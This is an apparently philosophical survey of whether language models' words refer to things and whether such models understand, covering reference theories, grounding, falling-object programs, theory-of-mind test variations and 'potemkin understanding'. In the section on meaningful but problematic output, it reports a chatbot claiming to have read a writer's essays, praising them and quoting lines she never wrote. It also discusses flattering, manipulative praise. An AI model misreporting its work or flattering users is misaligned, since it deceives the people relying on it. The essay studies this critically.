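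Part of the case against models is Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever meaning the word has. This is true only of the starting vector, and Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that models go on to distinguish fine-grained word senses. A model may therefore have something like Sita's two concepts.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better argument. They imagine people who speak a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings, and whose writing happens to have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on that writing would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, and write the same sentences. So nothing inside a model trained only on text makes "Madrid" stand for Madrid. That seems right, but it makes the word meaningless only if meaning has to come from inside the model.

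Stone and Stojnić argue that even people don't need the right intention each time they speak. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The answer is false and loses the point, although the contestant didn't intend to say anything about rats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the contestant at least intended to speak English. But the slip shows that a word can keep its ordinary meaning even when the speaker didn't intend to use it, so Sita's intention may only select between two meanings that "bat" already has.

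### Copies from a library

A photocopied biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even though the photocopier has no intentions. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald examine the view that language models are like photocopiers and libraries. On this view, the models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions of their own, so their words get their meaning only from human authors.

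The sentence about Madrid is an easy case because many people have written it before, but models also write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that copies single words at random from its training text. Each word keeps its reference, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, like sand that the wind had blown into letters. A second program takes that sentence from a book and replaces the name, giving "Plato was born in 1564". This new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think language models do this on a larger scale, since they write intelligibly if their training text was intelligible and would write gibberish if it was gibberish.

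Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligible text, not to its intelligibility. This doesn't show that a model's words aren't about anything. A photocopier responds only to marks on paper, but its copy of an essay about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare.

Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to make up a new name for a real historical figure of its choice and describe that person. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but if nobody had used it for him before, the model could not have copied that use from anyone. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a picture with typed characters and names its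 parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

Somebody else's intentions might give the new name its reference. The people who rated the model's answers during training are unlikely to be the source, because Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could also do the task well enough. The developers might have intended the model only to measure how probable sentences are. The user may intend the name to refer to someone, but a random process could have produced the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald find readers' intentions the most promising, but relying on them would count too many things as words. If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and reliably came before wet weather, people could learn from it, but it still wouldn't be an English word.

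Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have intentions, at least in the undemanding interpretivist sense. Stone and Stojnić disagree. They imagine a friend who plays the same game with another revolutionary, Paul Barras, in mind but muddles the history and describes Robespierre instead. They think the friend's text is about Robespierre, though one could equally say that the friend was talking about Barras and got him wrong. Still, the example suggests a way to defend the library view: "Marion Starlight" may refer to Robespierre because the familiar words around it describe him, and those words do come from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that, on the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention as well as a description.

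### Where a word comes from

People often refer to things they know almost nothing about. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use this fact to defend the view that language models' words can refer to things, with an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel actually proved. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. The name "Peano" refers to Peano when she uses it because she got it from people who used it for him.

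Mandelkern and Linzen argue that models can get their words in the same way. The words in a model's training text have "particular histories of meaningful use", so the text is more than a set of shapes. On this view, Claude's "Madrid" refers to the city because Claude got the word from people who used it for the city, some of whom lived there. The characters in Harnad's dictionary also have meanings, although the reader doesn't know them.

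The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this view, thought that a speaker must also intend to use a name as others did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has no such intention, so they aren't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that reference requires, at most, a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. They admit that they can't show that models have this intention, but they see no clear argument that models lack it.

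Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) applies the same approach to AI in general. They imagine a bank's neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a customer a score of 550. Studying its 150,000 or so connections won't explain why this number is a credit score. Cappelen and Dever compare this to examining the threads in a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable. With different training data, the same program could have worked out people's political affiliations instead. They think the meaning of a system's output depends largely on the system's history and surroundings.

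They propose that a name used by a system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received about that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that different people and places can share a name. If most of the training text containing "Muhammad" was about a famous boxer, a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. Similarly, a model writing about Birmingham, Alabama, might be referring to the English city. This would be a serious problem if a model stored everything about "Birmingham" together, but a model whose vectors depend on context can distinguish the two cities.

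Grindrod also thinks a model's words refer because of their history. He describes what the model lacks using the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers of the name "Madrid", such as people who live there, deal with the city directly and can add to what the community knows about it. Consumers only use the name and the information that goes with it, as we all do with "Aristotle". Grindrod counts language models as consumers. He adds that the ant's trail resembles a sentence by coincidence, whereas a model produces a word partly because people have found it useful in similar contexts.

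This is the most convincing account of the sentence about Madrid, because it explains Claude's words the way many philosophers already explain ours. We can refer to Aristotle only because a long chain of other people passed down his name. But since the account relies so heavily on those people, it reveals little about Claude.

### What is the model's training for?

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) ask how the vectors inside a language model could be about the world, which they call the "vector grounding problem". As Grindrod explains, they think an internal state is about something only if the state receives information from that thing and the system has acquired a function that involves the world. A frog's eyes, brain and tongue have the function of catching flies because catching them helped its ancestors survive. Because of that function, we can say that a frog that shoots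 its tongue at a speck of dirt has mistaken the dirt for a fly, and not just reacted to a speck.

Claude meets the first condition, since information about Madrid reached it through what people wrote. The second is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true. Mollo and Millière think later training can supply the missing function. If people reward a model for true answers about capitals, training favours internal states that match the facts. They also suggest that a prompt with worked examples can set a standard of correctness, and that a model may learn the rules of a game from records of play. So on their account, a state inside Claude could be about Madrid if training favoured it for getting facts about cities right.

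Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should make this difference when pretraining produces most of a model's ability. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, similarly thinks that training a model to follow guidelines leaves its core semantic abilities largely unchanged. But a state's function depends on what training selected it for, not on how much skill that training added, so a short period of training could give an existing state a new function.

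It is less clear what that function would be. People who rate answers reward what they believe or like, which isn't always true. Stone and Stojnić report that raters without expert knowledge often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a mistaken user. Training on their ratings might therefore give a model the function of pleasing people who have opinions about Madrid rather than tracking facts about the city. Developers automatically reward correct answers to some problems, but this doesn't obviously help with statements about cities.

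### Meaningful but problematic

Stone and Stojnić think chatbots probably lack intentions to communicate but still produce sentences with ordinary meanings. They think it is enough for a system to select words with the right history and combine them according to the conventions of the language and of conversation. They compare this with a chess program, which doesn't need to intend to follow the rules.

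Words such as "she" and "that" seem to be a problem for this view, because what they refer to changes from one occasion to the next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the speaker's intention determines what they refer to. Stone and Stojnić think the language has rules for this too, and give the example "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher is obviously the only woman the speaker could have meant. A grammatical convention seems to have overridden the speaker's intention.

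Stone and Stojnić also point out that we can call a chatbot's statements false only if they mean something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. It told her it would read them as an editor would, called one "a stunning piece" and later quoted lines she had never written, but it hadn't read the essays. Being able to call such statements false is a good reason to want them to have meanings, but examples such as the quiz contestant's slip are better evidence that they do.

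Calling the output meaningful therefore does not imply approval of it. Even truthful chatbots could be manipulative. Stone and Stojnić think that extravagant praise designed to keep a user talking would be manipulative even if the model had read the essays and the praise were deserved.

### Images, tools and robots

Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's words can refer without images, tools or a robot body, because "Madrid" already refers to the city when a model uses it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would probably say that adding images alone isn't enough, since the model receives these as vectors too. They say a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can't determine whether its vectors encode language or "the brain activity of a fish".

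Images matter more if grounding requires contact with the world that doesn't pass through words. A photograph of Madrid's Plaza Mayor carries information from the square to the model through light and a camera. A model that learned to recognise the square would have a link to Madrid that the octopus never had to either island. It could also make a new kind of mistake, such as taking a square in Lisbon for the Plaza Mayor. But it would probably still have learned the name from people's captions.

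Tools differ in what they add to a language model. A search engine mostly gives it more text, and Stone and Stojnić argue that retrieved documents don't make a model any better at recognising what a user needs to know. A hotel booking system acts on the model's words, so a model that confuses Madrid with Málaga leaves a traveller without a room, regardless of what anyone thought of the answer. If developers trained the model on such outcomes, there would be a stronger case that its internal states have the function that Mollo and Millière require.

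A robot could go further by walking through Madrid and correcting its map when it found a street closed. In Evans's terms, it could become a producer of information about the city. Searle would object, as he did to the robot reply, that its computer receives only more symbols. But a body can't be necessary for reference, since people who have never been to Spain can talk about Madrid.

### Meaningful sentences without understanding

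Stone and Stojnić describe a program that finds relevant passages in a collection of texts and joins them with simple paraphrases. They stipulate that the program is mindless, but its sentences would still have their ordinary meanings, and many would be true. If it wrote "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence would be about Madrid even though the program understood nothing.

The same thing can happen with people. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears somebody say that a bat is stuck in the window, but doesn't know which kind of bat they mean. She later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her report has a definite meaning, which depends on what the first speaker meant, but she doesn't know what it is, so she couldn't say whether the bat might bite.

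## What would a system need in order to understand something?

Sita can repeat what she overheard about the bat, but she doesn't know how it connects with other facts. Philosophers often start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts relate to each other. To explain the metaphor of "seeing", Chen and colleagues cite James Woodward's view that someone who understands a system can answer questions about what would happen if things were different. The viewer's question about moving an island to the equator is one example.

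Chen and colleagues (2026) set out the options for what it takes for a system S to understand a target T. Philosophers disagree about most of these, and Chen and colleagues don't try to settle the matter. Ability-based accounts hold that understanding consists in what S can do, while model-based accounts hold that it consists in what S has inside it, such as a representation whose structure matches that of T. Either kind of account can also require that S acquired its abilities or representations through some causal connection with T, that S has certain conscious experiences, or both.

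### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

The two programs that predict how far an object falls fare differently on these accounts. EQUATION computes d = ½gt². With g at 9.8 metres per second squared, it predicts a fall of 44.1 metres after three seconds. Real objects fall slightly less far because air slows them down. LOOK-UP's table contains measurements of real falls, which include the effect of the air, so LOOK-UP can get 83% of the test right when EQUATION gets only 76%.

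If understanding is doing well on this test, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But an ability-based account can require a more general ability. Suppose LOOK-UP's table covers only whole seconds, and someone asks how far an object falls in 2.5 seconds. LOOK-UP has no answer, while EQUATION predicts 30.6 metres. If understanding is the ability to handle new cases, EQUATION understands better. So two people who both hold ability-based accounts can still disagree about which program understands better.

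A programmer could improve LOOK-UP by having it average the two nearest entries. It would then predict a fall of 31.9 metres in 2.5 seconds, which is close to the correct distance if we ignore air resistance. But it would be useless for the Moon, where g is about 1.6. Someone can change one number in EQUATION and learn that an object there falls 3.2 metres in two seconds, whereas LOOK-UP would need new measurements of objects falling on the Moon.

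On a model-based account, EQUATION understands better than LOOK-UP, whatever their scores. It contains the relation between time and distance: doubling the time quadruples the distance. A physicist could work out the same relation from LOOK-UP's entries, but LOOK-UP doesn't use it. But EQUATION's formula is not quite true of objects falling through air, and philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to be accurate. Some point out that scientists understand real surfaces partly by imagining frictionless ones. Others reply that such idealisations help only because of what they get right. On either view, EQUATION deserves some credit, because it is right about the effect of gravity.

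Requiring the right history makes the comparison less clear. LOOK-UP's numbers come from real falling objects, so it meets the requirement, but perhaps only for a narrow target, such as how these objects fall in this air. The example leaves out where EQUATION's formula came from, though Chen and colleagues think its success is good evidence that real measurements shaped it somehow. If a random process had produced the formula, someone who insists on the right history would have to deny that EQUATION understands gravity, even though every prediction would be the same. Requiring conscious experience doesn't distinguish the programs, because presumably neither has any.

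### Is a good score understanding, or evidence of it?

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. Examiners treat a graduate's answers as evidence of an understanding of the law, the knowledge and skills that the graduate will use on cases that weren't on the exam. This inference works because people who can give those answers usually have that knowledge and those skills. It works for GPT-4 only if the same is true of GPT-4, and the score can't show that.

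AI researchers also mostly treat test scores as evidence of understanding, even when they talk as if the two were the same thing. Chen and colleagues note that researchers design tests with unusual cases, such as familiar objects photographed from odd angles, and regard failure on these as a failure to understand. Researchers also worry about models that are too well adapted to a popular test. This worry would make no sense if a high score were the same thing as understanding, because training a model on the test questions would then be a good way to make it understand.

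A more plausible ability-based account therefore treats understanding as a general ability that goes beyond any list of questions. But it is hard to tell which ability a system has shown. If EQUATION does well at predicting falls in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests would narrow this down but would never cover every case. Looking inside the system would help, because anyone who reads its formula can see that it leaves out air. So supporters of ability-based and model-based accounts both have good reason to examine a system's workings as well as test what it does.

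Model-based accounts have a different problem. Suppose researchers found Newton's law of gravitation in someone's brain, but the person regularly misapplied it. Most people would hesitate to say the person understood it. This suggests combining the two accounts, so that understanding requires an internal model that the system uses to produce its answers.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding by what the model has to contain. Conceptual understanding requires one internal representation that responds to the same thing under many descriptions, so that "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge both activate it. State-of-the-world understanding requires connections between such representations that match the facts, like one linking Michael Jordan to basketball.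 Principled understanding requires a rule that unifies many facts, so that the model doesn't have to memorise them one by one. In the map example, a model could represent Greenland and the fact that it looks too big on a Mercator map without having the rule that explains why.

Beckmann and Queloz think one model can work at all of these levels and also rely on memorised phrases and crude shortcuts. They therefore ask which mechanism produces a particular answer rather than how much language models understand in general. This question is better but harder to answer. A model might use the rule to work out what happens to an island at 60 degrees but recite its remarks about Greenland from memory, and a reader could not tell from the two answers which one was memorised. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, a machine may pass an ability-based standard while failing a model-based one.

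### What does the right history add?

A system's history matters most when we ask what its states are about. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". Its internal workings and accuracy may show which pictures it puts in that class, but the class means strawberries because people labelled pictures of strawberries when preparing its training data.

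They also imagine an AI therapist that has got to know a patient called Alex. It has never met another woman, Alex B., who is so similar that talking to her would have left it in the same internal state. It seems natural to say that the therapist understands Alex and doesn't understand Alex B. Yet if Alex B. arrived tomorrow, it would presumably respond to her just as well. Its history determines whom it understands, but not how well. Similarly, a model's training explains why its word "Madrid" stands for Madrid, but two models with equally good connections to the city could differ greatly in how well they understand it.

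A model's history can also affect its performance. Developers sometimes train models on text or images that other models produced, which can improve results even though it weakens the connection with the world. But when researchers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones, performance eventually collapses. The resulting models fail both a requirement about history and a requirement about ability, for the practical reason that they no longer reflect the original data.

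### Which system is supposed to understand?

People who say that "AI" understands something may have any of several things in mind. Chen and colleagues distinguish four:

- A base system is a general type of machine, such as language models built on a certain design. "Do language models understand language?" is like asking whether human beings do.
- A trained system is a particular model with fixed weights, such as GPT-4.
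- An embedded system is a trained model with resources it can use while it works, such as a search engine or a person's instructions. The human equivalent is a logic student with pencil and paper.
- A distributed system is the whole combination, such as a model together with the person prompting it. The understanding may belong to the combination and to none of its parts, as when people say that the scientific community understands something.

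Evidence about one system may be of little use in judging another. Suppose GPT-4 solves a logic problem only after a person breaks it into steps. It would be fair to say that they solved it together, but misleading to credit GPT-4 alone with understanding the problem, since the person may have done the difficult part. It would be even more misleading to draw a conclusion about language models in general. Some commercial products pass each question to one of several models without users knowing which, so outsiders can assess only the product.

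Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a further candidate, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. On this view, a user is talking to that entity rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. The proposal fits how chatbots run. A model's weights are only numbers until a computer uses them, and the company may process successive messages on different computers, each of which also serves other users. The record of the conversation, however, continues from one message to the next.

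In the map animation example, what the model has learned about the Mercator projection is in its weights, so it is available in every conversation. If the viewer explains that by "size" they mean the area on the screen, that information is available only in that conversation. So "it understands map projections" could be true of the trained model, while "it understands what I'm asking" could be true only of Chalmers's conversational entity. Chalmers's proposal also resembles the virtual mind reply to Searle, in which a process, and not the man or the apparatus, understands Chinese. Both identify something that might understand, without showing that it does. Chalmers describes these conversational entities only as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

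### Searle and the chatbot that passes every test

Searle thought that nothing could understand unless it was at least capable of consciousness. *Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) quotes his 2010 remark that the Chinese room shows a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". But the room is a poor argument for requiring consciousness, because the man inside is conscious and still understands no Chinese. He does lack the experience he has when he reads the English stories and knows what they are about. But he also can't point to a hamburger when he sees the Chinese word for it. Since he lacks both the experience and the ability, the example can't show which of them matters for understanding.

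Goldstein and Stanovsky try to separate two definitions of understanding with an imaginary chatbot called Z. Its code, weights and training data are all public, it does better than people on every test anyone could devise, and it seems to have no subjective experience. People who say Z understands use a functional definition, on which a system understands a task if it performs at least as well as a human expert, while those who say it doesn't use a definition that also requires subjective experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky argue that much of the disagreement about language models is a disagreement between these definitions.

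Someone might answer instead that it depends on how Z works, as Block would if Z were an enormous table of conversations. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z can't be a table, because a table is finite and people can always write a sentence that isn't in it. They add that Z can't rely on misleading patterns in its data, because some test would expose them. This is a good reason to think Z works in some better way, but people who hold a model-based account can accept this whole argument. They will say that passing every test is excellent evidence that Z has the right internal model, and that Z understands because it has that model. They answer yes without accepting the functional definition, so there are more than two positions.

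The functional definition is also oddly strict. A child who has learned how the chess pieces move and why a fork wins material understands something about chess, but plays much worse than an expert. By this definition the child doesn't understand chess at all, while a chess engine does.

### The case from imagination

An old tradition ties thought to the senses. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes Aristotle: "the soul never thinks without an image". A modern argument comes from the difference between believing something and grasping it. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, describes Jane, who has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the dangers. Then a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer, and Jane quits. She has learned nothing new about the risks of smoking, but she now grasps what she already believed.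 Similarly, people come to grasp how much larger the Sun is than the Earth when they see two familiar objects that differ in size by the same proportion.

Bourget considers two theories of what it is to grasp a thought. On the inferential theory, it is to be able to reason with the thought and act on it appropriately. On the phenomenal theory, it involves conscious experience. He thinks it is hard even to define how well someone grasps a thought on the inferential theory. If the measure is the share of the thought's consequences that a person can work out, everyone scores zero, because every thought has infinitely many consequences and a brain can work out only finitely many.

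His main objection is that people can reason well with a thought they don't grasp. Anyone who knows that the Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres can infer that the Sun is larger than a house. Yet Bourget says that if the exponent were 19, what was running through his mind would be the same. Another example is Mary, who, in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She could draw more conclusions about red than most people who see it every day, but she seems to grasp something new when she first sees a ripe tomato. Knut Nordby, who had no colour vision, wrote that his thorough theoretical knowledge couldn't help him understand the true nature of colours. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, agrees with Bourget that grasping is a matter of experience, and describes it as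 matching what we experience with what we think.

The examples of colour and of large numbers support different conclusions. Bourget accepts that hardly anyone grasps large numbers. He thinks we handle them by applying rules to symbols, which is why 7 × 100 = 700 looks obvious and the same multiplication in binary, 111 × 1100100 = 1010111100, doesn't. But astronomers who work this way understand the Sun very well by any ordinary standard. Mathematicians can't picture a six-dimensional sphere, but some of them understand it. If grasping requires a mental picture, then much scientific understanding doesn't require grasping. A machine might then understand things without being able to imagine anything, as an astronomer understands the Sun without being able to picture its volume of 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres.

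Mary's case is harder to answer, because she fails to understand something that people know mainly by experiencing it. The same may be true of some feelings. Chen and colleagues cite the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, even if she knows the word. But experience might be only the way people come to understand love, and the understanding itself might be an internal model that the experience leaves behind. If so, a system that acquired the same model in another way would understand love too. Nobody knows whether that is possible.

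### The case for understanding without consciousness

Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, uses Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is what an experience is like for whoever has it. Access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once, and a machine could have this without feeling anything. Masley argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they depend on aspects of access consciousness. If so, a scale model might help people grasp the size of the Sun because it gives them the ratio in a form they can easily compare and remember, not because of how it feels to look at it. Bourget could answer that people can also reason with the exact figure and still not grasp the Sun's size. But a long number is much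 harder to reason with, so the example doesn't clearly favour him.

*Understanding without Consciousness*, by Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, makes a more radical argument. It distinguishes the structure of meaning, which is how ideas connect with one another, from a person's conscious access to that structure. When the mathematician Évariste Galois introduced the idea of a group, it had consequences that neither he nor anyone else had thought of. The paper concludes that meaning doesn't depend on anyone's experiencing it, and that a language model can understand by being sensitive to the structure of meaning. On this view, Mary already had a complete structural understanding of colour, and seeing red only gives her a new way to access it. The paper agrees with Searle that nothing in his room understands Chinese, but argues that this is because the rulebook is too primitive, not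 because consciousness is missing.

The example of groups proves less than Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi need. It suggests that mathematical connections can hold without anyone being conscious of them, but nobody understands a consequence that nobody has thought of. They have a better example in dancing, which people can do skilfully while hardly aware of their movements. They think we can likewise distinguish understanding from conscious understanding. They also argue that meanings combine in ways that resemble the mathematics of quantum theory, both in people and in language models. If so, the resemblance may tell us something about how words work together, but it couldn't show that experience is unnecessary for understanding.

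Whether understanding requires consciousness probably depends on what is being understood. There is a serious case that consciousness is needed to understand what grief is like or what red looks like. The case is weak for map projections, because someone who could explain every distortion and predict how a new projection would look would understand them even if no picture ever came to mind. Lin similarly distinguishes functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which is embodied and experiential, and denies that language models have the human-like kind.

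### Choosing a criterion

Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found internal states in the system that correspond to the main features of anxiety, and another has found that the system does extremely well on tests. The third has studied how the system learned about anxiety, and the fourth asks whether it has ever felt anxious. More data won't settle their disagreement until they say what they mean by understanding.

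The system's purpose can help people choose among these requirements. Someone who wants a tool for sorting patients' questionnaires needs it to perform well on new patients, so a general ability may be enough. A psychologist who hopes to learn about anxiety by studying the system should care what is inside it. A patient who wants a companion may reasonably care whether it has ever felt anything. The last two rows of the table are requirements that people can add to any of the others, so the cases in each row pass or fail only that row's requirement.

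| Criterion | What it demands | What would count as evidence | Cases it admits | Cases it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a given test | Correct answers to those questions | The score, which settles the matter | LOOK-UP, at 83%, ahead of EQUATION, at 76% | Anyone who knows the subject but does badly on the test |
| General ability | Good answers to new questions, including what would happen if things were different | Results on unfamiliar cases | EQUATION; the chatbot Z | LOOK-UP; Clever Hans, who failed without his owner's cues |
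| Internal model in use | A structure that matches the target and helps produce the answers | Finding the structure, then changing it and seeing the answers change | EQUATION | LOOK-UP; Block's table of conversations; the person who has Newton's law in their brain but misapplies it |
| Added: the right history | A suitable causal connection with the target | Records of training data and past interactions | LOOK-UP, for the falls in its table; the AI therapist, for Alex | The AI therapist, for Alex B.; a formula that a random process produced |
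| Added: conscious experience | Experience relevant to the target | No generally accepted test | Mary, for red, after she leaves the room | Mary, for red, before she leaves; the chatbot Z, if it has no experience |

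## What do failures on altered questions show?

A teacher who suspects that a student has memorised the answers can change the questions. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor, who had concluded that the student could do arithmetic, now wonders whether the student cheated or had seen the questions before.

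Critics of language models often argue in this way, and Grzankowski and colleagues call the argument the robustness strategy:

1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So the capacity is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

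The argument only lowers our confidence, but a single failure can lower it a lot. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) imagines a machine that answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but we shouldn't conclude that it has almost learned to multiply. A memorised table of small products would explain both the successes and the failure.

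### Popcorn in a transparent bag

Ullman was testing for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Psychologists test it in children with stories in which a character comes to believe something false. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that the best language models passed such tests about as well as nine-year-olds. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. When the story continued "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

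Ullman made small changes that should have changed the answer. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It gave 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, and Mark moves the cat to a box before going out too. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although he had put it in the box himself. The model seems to have learned that such stories usually have a character who is wrong about where something is.

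Ullman also asked what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the transparent bag. GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, but an earlier version of the paper reported that it favoured chocolate. The difference apparently came from a typing error, an extra space before one of the sentences in the prompt.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out why models failed on transparent containers. They used 14 stories like one in which a woman is delighted to find a container of ice cream with a label that says "jam". The model had to say which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time. Pi and colleagues then spelled out one step of the reasoning at a time:

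| What the story added | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what it says | 27% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

So GPT-4 could usually work out what the woman liked once the story said what she knew. It had trouble inferring that she knew what was in the container from the fact that she had looked at it. Keller and Eisenmann suggest that models struggle with this because they learn about the world from text and have never seen a transparent bag. But telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside made no difference, so ignorance about transparent things is probably not the cause.

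Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns but had a less robust theory of mind than people have. That seems fair, because knowing that people find things out by looking is part of understanding minds. But people's theory of mind may not be very robust either, as they cite a study in which human participants also did relatively badly when the container was transparent.

### Do newer models still fail?

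Since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several of these, including GPT-5 and Claude. They wrote new stories using the principles behind Ullman's changes, because the models might have seen his published stories in training. The reasoning models handled alterations more consistently than models that didn't reason first.

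De Haan and colleagues think the newer models have become better at finding the correct answer but have not acquired a fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds. But Ullman's evidence against GPT-3.5 was that small changes to the questions made it answer wrongly. If that was a reason to deny that a model had theory of mind, coping with such changes is some reason to think a model has it. De Haan and colleagues can hardly object, since for the purposes of their paper they treat acting as if one had a skill as the same as having it.

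Ullman expected later models to pass and thought people could still reasonably doubt them. Like Block, he holds that we judge intelligence partly by the process behind the behaviour. He also warned that once researchers publish a set of altered questions, developers can train models on it, and he apologised in a footnote for probably making this problem worse. The possibility of such training is a good reason to discount models' success on his own stories, but a weaker reason to discount their success on stories that de Haan and colleagues had just written.

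A model may also correctly infer what someone knows but not use that inference to predict what they will do. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes a story from a 2024 study in which Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The chips inside are mouldy. Models correctly answered that Mary doesn't know this, but when asked what she would do next, they often predicted that she would report the mouldy chips instead of paying for them.

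### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for such gaps between what models can state and what they can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme, and recognised the error when asked. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the villages that were only façades.

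They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Suppose f* is the correct interpretation of a concept and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A good exam is a set of questions S such that

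if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

No human can answer all the exam questions correctly without understanding the concept. But a model might interpret the concept in a way no human would. It could then answer every exam question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere.

To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But even for concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. The models also had to judge whether given examples were genuine, and they got about 28% of these judgements wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports this failure rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that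 guessing scores 1.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether the models had consistent but mistaken ideas of the concepts. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether the item was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, so its problem wasn't just a consistent misunderstanding. The reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time, but it did worse than GPT-4o on another test, in which models wrote questions, answered them and graded the answers.

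The weak point of the study is its claim that people who understand the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues support this with examples, but they didn't give people the same tasks. Many students can define iambic pentameter but can't write a line of it. The study does show that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept, but it doesn't rule out that a person could succeed and fail in the same way.

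### Two thousand people in a line

An experiment from October 2026 raises the same issue with a very simple rule. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) describe a line of people in sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", shuffle the sentences, and ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. They then reword some of the sentences, for example as "Bob is behind Amy". The rule is the same however long the line is, so anyone who has mastered it should answer both versions correctly.

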